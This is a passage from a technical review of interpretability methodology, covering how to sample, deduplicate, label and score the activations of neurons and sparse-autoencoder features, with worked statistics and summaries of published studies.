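In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research needs similar controls, and reports that several popular methods give plausible explanations of random networks. It suggests controls such as randomizing all the weights, randomizing only one block, rotating a representation at random, or using a checkpoint from partway through training.

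In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs on Pythia models with trained and random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each SAE, they labeled 100 features and scored how well a language model could use each label to tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model and differed more in small models.

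Their control experiment suggests this happens because a random model still gives a word the same starting vector every time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. When the researchers instead gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, scores fell to near chance. They also found that features of random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while in trained models, feature activations were spread over more tokens in later layers.

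A high score for a label such as "the word 'return'" is poor evidence that the model has learned anything beyond telling words apart. A label that covers many different words is harder to get from a random model. Counting the distinct peak tokens on a top list quickly shows whether the label covers one word or many.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and made parts of the SAE random. In one version, the direction each feature writes had to stay close to its random starting point. The labels for this version's features, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE.

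This result is less damning than it sounds, because the directions had to keep a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with their starting points, which leaves up to 36% of their squared length free to change. The weights that determine when a feature is active could also change without limit. When the researchers fixed those weights at random values, which is closer to ranking text by a random direction, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Some still had good labels, and 30% is more than 20,000 features in a set of 73,728. A few well-labeled features chosen from a large set are therefore weak evidence about the method that produced them.

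### Rare triggers

A top list can also miss the strongest trigger because it doesn't occur in the sample. If a pattern occurs independently at a rate of $p$ per token, the chance that it appears at least once in $N$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}$$

For a pattern that occurs once in 10 million tokens, the chances are:

| Tokens in the sample | At least one occurrence | At least three |
|---|---|---|
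| 1 million | 10% | 0.02% |
| 10 million | 63% | 8% |
| 30 million | 95% | 58% |
| 63 million | 99.8% | 95% |

The last column matters because one odd passage looks like noise, and readers usually want about three before they call something a pattern.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate of a pattern that never appears in the sample. A pattern with a rate of $3/N$ has about a 5% chance of not appearing in $N$ tokens, since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05. If a researcher finds no occurrence in 30 million tokens, the 95% upper limit on the rate is one in 10 million, which still allows 1,000 occurrences in 10 billion tokens.

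These figures are optimistic because real triggers cluster. Suppose the pattern has the same average rate but occurs 20 times in each document that contains it. Such a document appears on average once in 200 million tokens, so a sample of 30 million tokens has a 14% chance of including one. For clustered patterns, $N$ should be the number of documents, not tokens.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in Pythia-70M that responds to many unrelated word sequences, such as "prime factors". They first examined it on 300 million tokens of the Pile. When they used 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 passages that activated it most contained German words beginning with "Schönhe", as in "Schönheit" (beauty). If those 16 were the only occurrences, a random sample of 300 million tokens would have a 62% chance of containing none of them.

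The larger corpus also changed the meaning of "top 20". The top 20 entries are the highest one in 15 million in a corpus of 300 million tokens and the highest one in 500 million in a corpus of 10 billion, so a list of fixed length contains rarer events as the corpus grows. To compare two corpora, a researcher can keep the fraction constant, which here means taking the top 667 entries from the larger corpus and reading 20 of them at random.

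Another way to find rare patterns is to search text chosen for the purpose. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to respond only to French, and they point out that ruling out rare exceptions means reading its top passages in text where one expects little French. Targeted text also needs far fewer tokens. Suppose a pattern occurs once in 10 million tokens overall but only in German, and German makes up 1% of the corpus. The pattern then occurs once in 100,000 tokens of German, so 300,000 tokens of German give the same 95% chance of seeing it at least once as 30 million tokens of the mixture. However, someone has to guess that German is worth searching.

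### Duplicates and crowded documents

Repeated text can push all other contexts off the top list. Suppose 1,200 web pages contain the same license notice, and a unit has its highest activation on it. Copies of the notice then fill all 1,000 places on the list. Removing the duplicates afterward leaves a single entry, because the program has already discarded all the lower values.

The program therefore has to check for copies while it builds the list. One way is to compute a short fingerprint of the 50 tokens up to each peak and reject a new entry if its fingerprint is already in the list. This also catches pages that differ only after the peak. The check takes little computation, but it misses copies with a different name or date. Approximate matching catches those, though it is slower and may merge passages whose small differences matter. The program should also count the copies it rejects,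 because a text that appears thousands of times on the web may have appeared thousands of times in training, and a unit may have learned to respond to it.

One long document can also take up many places in a list, even if none of its text repeats. De Schamphelaere and colleagues prevent this by allowing only one entry per document. The program can apply this cap by finding the unit's highest activation in each document before updating the list. Each entry needs the original document's number, because a cap on 256-token pieces would still let a book supply hundreds of entries. A capped list doesn't show how often the unit is active within a document, and the cap changes the unit's tail share. The safest approach is to measure dominance on an uncapped list and read contexts from a capped one.

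Neither remedy deals fully with boilerplate, such as menus, cookie notices and exam instructions, where a fixed template surrounds changing words. One can count how many documents contain the 20 tokens before a peak and flag the entry if the count exceeds, say, ten. Keeping flagged entries in a separate list takes a little longer than deleting them, but deletion would make a unit that responds to cookie notices look as if it responded to something else.

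### Start tokens, padding and short contexts

Programs process texts in batches and add padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. Padding isn't text, so activations on it should never enter a ranking. A correct mask is enough to exclude them.

Programs may also join several short documents into one sequence to avoid padding. Unless they block attention between the documents, an activation in one document can depend on the unrelated document before it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) uses one document per sequence and excludes padding. Using one document per sequence takes more computation when many documents are short.

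Start tokens need more care, because their activations are real and the model uses them. Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variation in a model's vectors lies along a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell from 97% to 3% when they excluded the first position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it was still 99.7% after the same exclusion. Routinely dropping the first token would therefore solve the problem in Llama but barely reduce it in Qwen. Checking the positions of the remaining extremes takes little time. A label based on the remaining tokens no longer covers everything the unit does, so the researcher should state the exclusion in the label.

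Cutting documents into short pieces creates artificial first tokens. Ten million tokens make about 39,000 pieces of 256 tokens. Without a start marker, each piece begins with an arbitrary word, and there are enough of these words to fill a list of 1,000 many times over.

Short pieces also leave out context that some units need to activate. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with about 131,000 features. They found that 15% of the features never activated on 256-token pieces, compared with 5% on 1,024-token pieces, the length used to train the SAE. But 10 million tokens make only about 9,800 pieces of 1,024 tokens, so getting as many separate passages as with 256-token pieces requires four times as much text.

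The labeler may be given even less context. Paulo and colleagues gave their labeling model only 32 tokens per example, because longer examples would have required using fewer examples or paying for a stronger model.

### Matching the corpus to the training data

Paulo and colleagues also replaced their corpus with a version of the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data. On that corpus, only 1% of the features never activated, even with 256-token pieces. So a feature may seem dead or have a strange theme because the corpus lacks the text that usually activates it.

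The best corpus for a first reading is a sample of the data the model or its SAE was trained on. Many developers don't publish that data, so researchers often have to use an approximation. A second corpus should come from the setting where people will use the label. If they will use it in an alarm for medical conversations, for instance, the second corpus should contain medical conversations.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets, although reading four takes about four times as long as reading one. It helps to rank each dataset's passages separately and print the activations beside them. If "song titles" reaches 0.9 on Quora and the top date sentence on Wikipedia reaches only 0.3, the two themes don't deserve equal weight.

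### Choosing a unit and testing it on the same text

Suppose 20% of the tokens in a corpus are biological terms, and a researcher counts them in the top 100 tokens of each of 2,048 channels. If no channel responds selectively to any kind of token, each list is a random draw, and the number of biological terms averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The channel with the most would still have around 35 by chance. Recounting on the same text would give 35 again, but on new text that channel's count would fall to about 20.

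A correction for multiple tests helps if the researcher can't get new text. At the usual 5% level, 2,048 tests produce about 100 false findings, so a standard correction divides the level by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.00002. Weak but real preferences no longer pass at this stricter level.

Separate test text is better because it also accounts for choices that nobody counted, such as rewording a label after reading the passages. The researcher should divide the corpus before looking at any activations. The division should be by document, with copies and pages from the same template kept together, so that related text doesn't end up on both sides. Holding back half of 60 million tokens lowers the chance of finding a pattern that occurs once in 10 million tokens during the first reading from 99.8% to 95%. If the label fails and the researcher rewrites it to fit the failures,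 the next test needs new documents.

A test of a label needs at least some text from a different source, because held-out documents from the same corpus can't expose the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. The label "song titles" would probably pass a test on fresh Quora questions, because questions from the same cluster would rank highest again.

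## What the top of the range leaves out

A label can pass tests on new text from several sources and still describe little of what a unit does. A neuron's top 1,000 activations over 10 million tokens cover one token in 10,000, and the neuron can also affect the output on the other 9,999. A label based on the top passages may be incomplete if much of the unit's effect comes from other inputs and those inputs don't resemble the top ones.

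### How much of the effect comes from the top inputs

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, made an early measurement of this on the image network ResNet-50. They set one channel at a time to zero and ran the network on 50,000 test images. For each image $x_i$, they compared the results with and without channel $k$:

$$I_k(x_i) = \frac{\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_k(x_i) - \Delta L_k(x_i)}{2}$$

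The first term is the channel's effect on whether the network classifies the image correctly, as a fraction of all its correct answers. The second is its effect on the loss, a measure of error, as a fraction of the total loss. A positive $I_k$ means that the channel helps. They then sorted the $n$ images by the channel's average activation, highest first, and calculated the share of the channel's total effect that comes from the top fraction $\beta$. They call this share *Top Impact*:

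$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta n} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}$$

If every image mattered equally, $TI_k(\beta)$ would equal $\beta$. The averages over channels were:

| Top images | Share of effect, all layers | Multiple of an equal share | First layer | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.258% | 8.6 | 0.054% | 0.319% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 1.52% | 7.6 | 0.319% | 2.01% |
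| 1,000 (2%) | 10.2% | 5.1 | 2.74% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 31.4% | 3.1 | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 (50%) | 77.5% | 1.5 | 55.2% | 84.6% |

An image among the top 15 has on average 8.6 times the effect of a typical image, so it makes sense to look at those first. But over 98% of the total effect comes from images outside the top 100, and more than two thirds comes from outside the top 5,000. The difference between top images and the rest is smallest in the first layer, where an image in the top 10% has only about 1.2 times the effect of the average image.

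These figures probably overstate what the top images leave out, because Top Impact adds up the sizes of effects and ignores their signs, so opposite effects don't cancel. Suppose a channel lowers the loss by 1 on each of its top 100 images and changes it by 0.01, randomly up or down, on each of the other 49,900. The sizes add up to 100 for the top images and 499 for the rest, so the top 100 account for only 17% of the total. If the signs are kept, the effects on the rest typically add up to about 2 in either direction, and nearly all the net benefit comes from the top 100. The small effects are real, since the network gives the same result every time, but they may have no pattern that a label could describe. But if the signs are kept, a channel that helps with dogs and does equal harm with cats would seem to have no effect. Reporting both sums would show how much the result depends on whether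 the signs are kept.

Zeroing a channel may also inflate the share of ordinary images, because it removes the constant part of the channel's activation. Replacing the channel with its average would barely affect images whose activation is near that average, so the top images' share would probably be higher. Oikarinen and Weng use the average as a baseline elsewhere in the paper, but not for Top Impact.

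Top Impact also doesn't measure whether images lower in the range have a different theme. In one of the paper's examples, channel 140 is active on birds over most of its range, although the type of bird changes, so "birds" is a reasonable label. Channel 136 is active on snow and skiing at the top of its range and on dog-like animals lower down, so a label based only on its top images would miss the animals.

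### Drawing passages from every band

Reading a sample from each part of the range is a cheap way to find such cases. Suppose an SAE feature is active on 100,000 tokens of a corpus. Its activations are roughly exponentially distributed, with a mean of 1 and a maximum of 10. One can divide them into five bands of equal width, or into five bands with equal numbers of tokens:

| Band | Equal width | Tokens | Share of total activation | Equal count (20,000 tokens each) |
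|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–2 | 86,500 | 60% | 0–0.22 |
| 2 | 2–4 | 11,700 | 31% | 0.22–0.51 |
| 3 | 4–6 | 1,580 | 7% | 0.51–0.92 |
| 4 | 6–8 | 190 | 1% | 0.92–1.61 |
| 5 | 8–10 | 30 | 0.3% | 1.61–10 |

Bands with equal token counts are a poor choice for finding where a theme changes, because the highest band runs from 1.61 to 10 and a random draw from it will rarely include a value above 6. Bands of equal width cover the whole range of values, but the top band may contain so few tokens that they all come from two or three documents. Real units can be just as skewed. For one ResNet-50 channel, Oikarinen and Weng report a maximum of 7.84, with 90% of images below 1.13 and only 50 above 4.59.

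For this feature, a reader could take the passages with the ten highest activations and eight random passages from each of the five equal-width bands, 50 in all. The reader should check for duplicates as usual, shuffle the passages and hide their activations to avoid judging weak examples more harshly. The reader can then draft a label from the top ten and use the 40 random passages to see how far down the range it applies.

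Suppose the label fits 8, 8, 6, 4 and 1 of the eight passages sampled from each band, going from the highest band to the lowest. That is 27 of 40, or 68%, but this figure gives the 30 tokens in the top band as much weight as the 86,500 in the bottom one. Weighting each band by its number of tokens gives 18%, which is an estimate of the label's recall. Weighting by total activation gives about 30%. All three figures come from the same 40 judgments, so a report needs to state which weighting its percentage uses.

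The 18% is also very uncertain, because the lowest band holds most of the tokens and only one of the eight passages drawn from it fit. The true share in that band could be anywhere from 0.3% to 53%. Eight draws per band are enough to notice a change of theme, but a reliable overall percentage requires many more draws from the lowest band.

### Are weak activations just noise?

One reply is that weak activations don't mean much, so a label shouldn't have to cover them. The best evidence comes from two Anthropic studies that measured the *specificity* of SAE features at different activation levels. Specificity is the share of a feature's activations that fit its label, which is also the label's recall.

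In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer model. Arabic script is easy to identify from its characters, so they could check millions of tokens automatically. It makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Among those active tokens, Arabic script makes up 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5.

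Even the weakest activations are therefore about 190 times as likely as a random token to be on Arabic script, so they aren't pure noise, although three quarters of them don't fit the label. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the activations by size, most of the total came from Arabic script.

Most labels don't correspond to a set of characters, so in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well labels fitted. It rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features of Claude 3 Sonnet, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). The strongest activations all fitted well, and the ratings fell as activations weakened. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on other bridges, monuments and tourist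 attractions. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so a typical feature may be less specific.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for the decline, and one can look for signs of each in the weak passages:

- The activation may represent the model's confidence. Weak passages should then be ambiguous, and adding a clear mention of the topic should raise the activation.
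- The feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The weak passages should then be close relatives of the label, such as other San Francisco landmarks.
- Another feature with a similar direction may interfere. That feature should then be strongly active on the same passages.
- The label may be slightly wrong. A reworded label should then fit both the strong and the weak passages.

They also suggest that the SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, which is harder to see from the passages alone.

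Two features in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) respond to a wider range of text than their top activations show. One activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general, such as a passage about sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq, so "armed conflict" might be a better label for it. The other activates most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle. Some of its weaker activations are on text about other spacecraft and some are on text unrelated to spacecraft, so no simple rewording of its label would cover them all.

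Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little. They report that setting activations below a threshold to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. They add that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behavior. That claim is compatible with Top Impact because it is about a single input, while Top Impact's is about a total. In the invented feature above, the average activation is about 13 times as large in the top band as in the bottom band, yet the top band supplies only 0.3% of the total activation. The types of unit also differ, since an SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens, where removing it changes nothing, while many image channels are active to some degree on almost every image.

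How much weak activations matter depends on how the feature is used. An alarm that goes off only above 6 needs a label that is accurate for activations above 6. Switching the feature off removes the weak activations too, so they matter for that use.

### When the largest values are negative

A list of the highest activations also leaves out the lowest ones, which can have a quite different theme. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, describe such a neuron in a small model that was trained on simple stories and has zeros for about 98% of its weights. The neuron's highest values, from 3.5 to 3.9, fall on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". Its lowest, from −7.2 to −6.4, are mostly on "is" and "are".

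A ranking by absolute value would show only the second group at the top. Every token below −3.9 would come before the first speech verb. If the values were normally distributed, that would be about 4% of all tokens, so in a corpus of a million tokens the first speech verb would rank around 40,000th.

Ranking by standard score instead of absolute value reverses the order. The neuron's mean is −2.0 and its standard deviation is 1.1, so the speech verbs are 5.0 to 5.4 standard deviations above the mean, while "is" and "are" are only 4.0 to 4.7 below it. Absolute values are larger on the negative side because they are measured from zero, which is nearly two standard deviations above the mean.

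These values also come from before the activation function, which here is GELU, a function similar to SiLU. GELU leaves 3.9 at 3.9, turns the mean of −2.0 into about −0.05, and turns −7.2 into practically zero. The neuron therefore writes a lot to the residual stream on "whispered" and almost nothing on "is" or on an average token. Ranking the values after GELU would put the speech verbs back at the top. The gated neurons described earlier are different because their large negative activations change the stream. Before reading a negative tail, one has to know whether later layers receive those values.

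The negative values can still help to explain what keeps the neuron inactive. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined its input weights by setting each one to zero and finding the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. They divide the 20 weights with the strongest effects into five groups:

| Weights | Where they matter |
|---|---|
| 6 | verbs of speech, which raise the neuron's value |
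| 3 | verbs of thought, such as "believed", which lower it |
| 1 | "would" and "could", which lower it |
| 7 | commas and periods between clauses |
| 3 | narrower cases, such as "as" |

The punctuation weights account for much of the negative response to "is" and "are", because in these stories the two verbs tend to come one or two tokens after a comma or period. "Forms of 'to be'" may be the wrong label even for the negative tail. Testing "is" in sentences with no punctuation shortly before it would help separate the two explanations. Some of the grouping is tentative, since the weight for "would" and "could" did not pass the researchers' test for a reliable description.

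### Describing a unit in several parts

If different parts of the range have different themes, a single label is bound to be incomplete. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in image $x$, and the method fits the weights $w_i$ to activations over the whole range. For channel 136, the largest weights are on snowmobiles (2.78), skis (2.60) and sleds (1.97). The earlier methods in the comparison describe only the top of this channel's range and miss the dogs. Across the last layers of ResNet-50, the weighted sums use 4.7 concepts on average, and their predictions correlate with the true activations of new images at 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method.

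A weighted sum is easier to read than a separate description for each band of the activation range. Oikarinen and Weng discuss a method by La Rosa and colleagues (2023) that divides the range into five bands and describes each with a logical combination of concepts. The descriptions cover the range, but a reader has to keep track of about 15 concepts per unit.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) start from a known concept instead. Their method, NeuronLens, runs texts about the concept through a model, records a channel's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on those texts, and assigns the concept to the range from $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ to $\mu + 2.5\sigma$. This range can lie anywhere among the channel's values, so a concept in the middle is as easy to find as one at the top.

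To test the ranges, they tried to make models lose a single concept. They set the chosen channels to zero either on every input or only when the value was inside the concept's range. With 30% of the channels in one late layer of Llama-3.2-3B, both methods cut accuracy on the target news topic by about 93 percentage points. Zeroing the channels on every input also cut accuracy on the other topics by 66 points and raised perplexity on ordinary text from 7.0 to 12.8. Zeroing only the values inside the range cut accuracy on the other topics by 48 points and raised perplexity to 8.0.

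The equal damage to the target topic is expected, because the range covers nearly all of that topic's values. The smaller damage to the other topics is more informative. It shows that the topics' ranges differ to some extent, but a loss of 48 points means they also overlap a lot. In their Llama results for texts expressing different emotions, 42% of the comparisons between two concepts had more than 75% overlap, and only 4% had less than 25%. For a BERT model fine-tuned to sort encyclopedia articles by category, 86% had less than 25% overlap. The method may work best where training has already separated the categories. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues propose a score for this separation in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, which would make it easier to compare SAE features with a model's own units.

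NeuronScope, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), looks for several meanings per neuron without a list of concepts. A language model writes broad descriptions from a neuron's top passages, and a second step splits them into single conditions. The program then groups similar conditions. A language model rewrites one description per group up to five times, guided by how well each version predicts the neuron's activations. Neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 descriptions in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and true activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.45 to 0.51 in layer 5 of the Llama model.

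NeuronScope starts from the top passages, so it can divide the top of the range into several themes but can't find one that occurs only lower down, such as the dogs of channel 136. Its descriptions can also overlap, so counting them doesn't give the number of separate meanings. For one Llama neuron, the three descriptions are the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for their institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Each is a special case of the next, so the neuron may have only one meaning, described at three levels of detail. Testing it on towns without a well-known institution would show which level fits.

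## Writing a label and scoring it

A label is a prediction that a unit is active on every input that fits the label and inactive on every other input. This covers millions of inputs that nobody has read, so a label can be wrong even if it fits every passage its writer saw.

### Common errors

In 2024 the research group EleutherAI described two ways a label can be wrong, using an SAE feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it includes "bus stop", where the feature is inactive. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't stop".

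Other labels miss the context or spelling that a unit depends on. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from GPT-2 XL, an early language model. GPT-4 had written the labels for OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which covered about 300,000 neurons.

| Label | Neuron active in | Neuron inactive in |
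|---|---|---|
| the word "most" and words of comparison | "most people" | "the most talented artist" |
| color-related words | "violet and pink" | "magenta" |
| four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" |
| reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" |

In the first row, the neuron was active where "most" means "the majority of" and inactive where the word forms a superlative, so GPT-4 may have overlooked the context. In the second row, GPT-2 XL splits "magenta" into the tokens "mag" and "enta", so the neuron may respond to particular tokens rather than to colors in general. One sentence of each kind isn't enough to confirm either explanation.

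Language models are prone to spelling errors because they receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write sentences to fit various labels, most of its mistakes were on labels about spelling, so they checked those with a program. People overlook spelling too. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers checked labels of SAE features, and one reported that surface patterns were easier to miss than patterns of meaning.

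A label can also describe what activates a unit but miss how the unit affects the model's output. EleutherAI examined a feature in a Pythia model that was active on function words and punctuation. Those tokens had little in common, but the feature raised the probability that the next word would be "she", "her" or a related pronoun. The label "function words and punctuation" fits the passages but misses the feature's apparent role.

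EleutherAI also found that the labels language models wrote for 350 features were similar to those a person wrote for 35. The choice of passages mattered more. Models shown only the top passages wrote narrow labels, while those shown passages from the whole activation range wrote labels that also fitted weaker activations. Asking a model to reason step by step tended to make its labels vaguer.

### Precision and recall

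Oikarinen, Yan and Weng use a small example to separate the two ways a label can fail. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the first three, so the correct label is "pet". The last column below is *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of images that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

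| Label | Images that fit | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Precision is the share of images fitting the label on which the neuron is active, and recall is the share of activating images that fit the label. The labels "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision and "animal" has perfect recall, but only "pet" has both.

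The usual check of a label is to show people the top examples and ask how many fit. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this measures recall alone. Let $A$ be the set of inputs on the top list, which count as active, and let $C$ be the set of all inputs that fit the label. The raters' score is

$$s = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|}$$

Inputs that are active and fit the label are true positives (TP), and inputs that are active but don't fit are false negatives (FN). Every input in $A$ is one or the other, so $|A| = TP + FN$ and

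$$s = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

which is the definition of recall. Precision is $|A \cap C|/|C|$, and its denominator includes inputs outside $A$ that no rater saw. One could add any number of those inputs to $C$ without changing $s$. The label "anything at all" would therefore get a perfect score.

Even the recall is measured only on inputs from the top list. In the earlier example with five activation bands, the label fitted all the sampled passages in the top band but only about 18% of activations overall.

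Some researchers swap the terms precision and recall. They treat the unit as a detector for the label, so they call the share of activating inputs that fit the label precision. Zhou and colleagues did this when they had crowd workers mark which of a unit's top images fitted a theme. In this report's terms, they measured recall.

### An early test of both errors

OpenAI scored its labels by simulation. Given a label, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on each token of some texts, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. The labels for about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues tested the labels of a random 300 of these neurons for false positives and false negatives.

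To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each into a sentence. Then they ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL to see whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the label. They checked the material by hand, found over 95% of the sentences valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

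The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real labels did carry information. But these were GPT-4's most confident labels, and on average the neuron was inactive on more than a third of the examples that should have activated it. (A separate test, which changed the neurons' activations, found little sign that they influenced the output as the labels implied.)

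The exact figures depend on the threshold. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as active, so a stricter threshold would lower precision and probably raise recall. Precision also gives each listed word equal weight, however rare it is in ordinary text.

They then used a small classifier that weighted the activations of several neurons to predict whether an input fitted a label. With the 16 neurons whose labels were most similar to the label being tested, F1 rose to 0.73. With 16 random neurons it was 0.69, so most of the performance did not depend on choosing neurons by their labels.

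F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's own score. All 300 labels had scored at least 0.8, a range too narrow to show much correlation, but a high score also doesn't guarantee precision. OpenAI calculated the score on ten texts, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If a test uses the two years equally often, the label's precision is 0.5. All five top texts contain "2000", so only the random texts could reveal the mistake. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 99.5% chance that none of the five random texts does, and the wrong label then gets a perfect score. Finding the mistake with 95% probability would take about 3,000 random texts, but one sentence written to include "2001" would also reveal it.

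### Which scores detect a wrong label

Researchers have scored labels in many other ways. Oikarinen and colleagues collected 18 measures, many of them from 19 earlier studies, and tested whether each could distinguish a correct label from a deliberately damaged one. They started from a list of which inputs fit the correct label.

- In the *missing-labels test*, they removed half the marks at random, which makes the label too narrow.
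- In the *extra-labels test*, they marked random additional inputs until there were twice as many marks, which makes the label too broad.

A useful measure should fall in both cases. The researchers counted how often it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, for real units in image and language models and for simulated units that matched their labels perfectly. To pass, a measure had to fall for more than 90% of units in every test.

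Five measures passed both tests: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Recall did not fall for any unit in the extra-labels test, as the proof implies. Precision fell for only 46% of the real units in the missing-labels test. Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the label predicts correctly, failed both tests.

Accuracy fails because most units are active on few inputs. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of a million tokens. The measures then take these values:

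| Measure | Correct label | Half the marks missing | Twice as many marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |

A label that is twice as broad as it should be loses only 0.0001 in accuracy, because it still correctly predicts that the unit is inactive on more than 999,000 tokens. A label that matches no tokens would also have an accuracy of 0.9999.

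Correlation is a good measure only if the sample is good. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it on 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, the correlation dropped for only 60% of the real units in the extra-labels test, compared with 99.9% when they sampled evenly. The table's example shows why. The overly broad label has 100 false marks among a million tokens, so 25 random tokens have a 0.25% chance of including one. Otherwise, the label looks perfect. OpenAI's ten-text score has the same weakness, as do later SAE feature scores that mix top and random texts.

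In a second comparison, the researchers used units whose function they already knew, such as the outputs of an image classifier. They scored many pairs of units and labels with each measure and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, and recall 0.67. Correlation on top and random inputs reached only 0.66. Precision scored 0.80, almost as high as F1, despite failing the missing-labels test. Known outputs are simpler than most hidden units, so this comparison is better evidence about the order of the measures than about how well they would perform on other units.

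Cosine similarity passed both tests, but unlike correlation, it changes if you add a constant to all of a unit's activations. Correlation is therefore safer for channels with a large constant part, such as channel 334 in Gemma 2.

Generated text has a different problem when, for example, a researcher compares 20 sentences about chess written by a language model with a corpus that may also contain text about chess. Counting the whole corpus as "not chess" removes marks from the correct label, as the missing-labels test does. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using generated sentences only for precision and judging whether corpus text fitted the label when they measured recall.

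### Human ratings over the whole range

Calculating the correlation requires a judgment for every input, or at least for a representative sample. On a standard set of 50,000 images, paying three people to judge whether each image fits one label costs about $600. A small random sample is cheaper but often useless. If one image in a thousand fits the label, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of including none that fit.

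Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, in *Beyond Top Activations*, a paper for the 2026 CVPR conference on computer vision, reduce the cost in two ways. The first is *importance sampling*. The correlation between activations $a_i$ and judgments $c_i$ is an average over all $N$ images:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{a_i-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{c_i-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

A few images, usually those with high activations that also fit the label, contribute much more to the score than the others. An image-text model predicts which images fit, and a program selects images with probability proportional to their expected contribution. It then corrects for the selection, so an image ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much. Raters still see some images with low activations, which a list of only the top activations would leave out.

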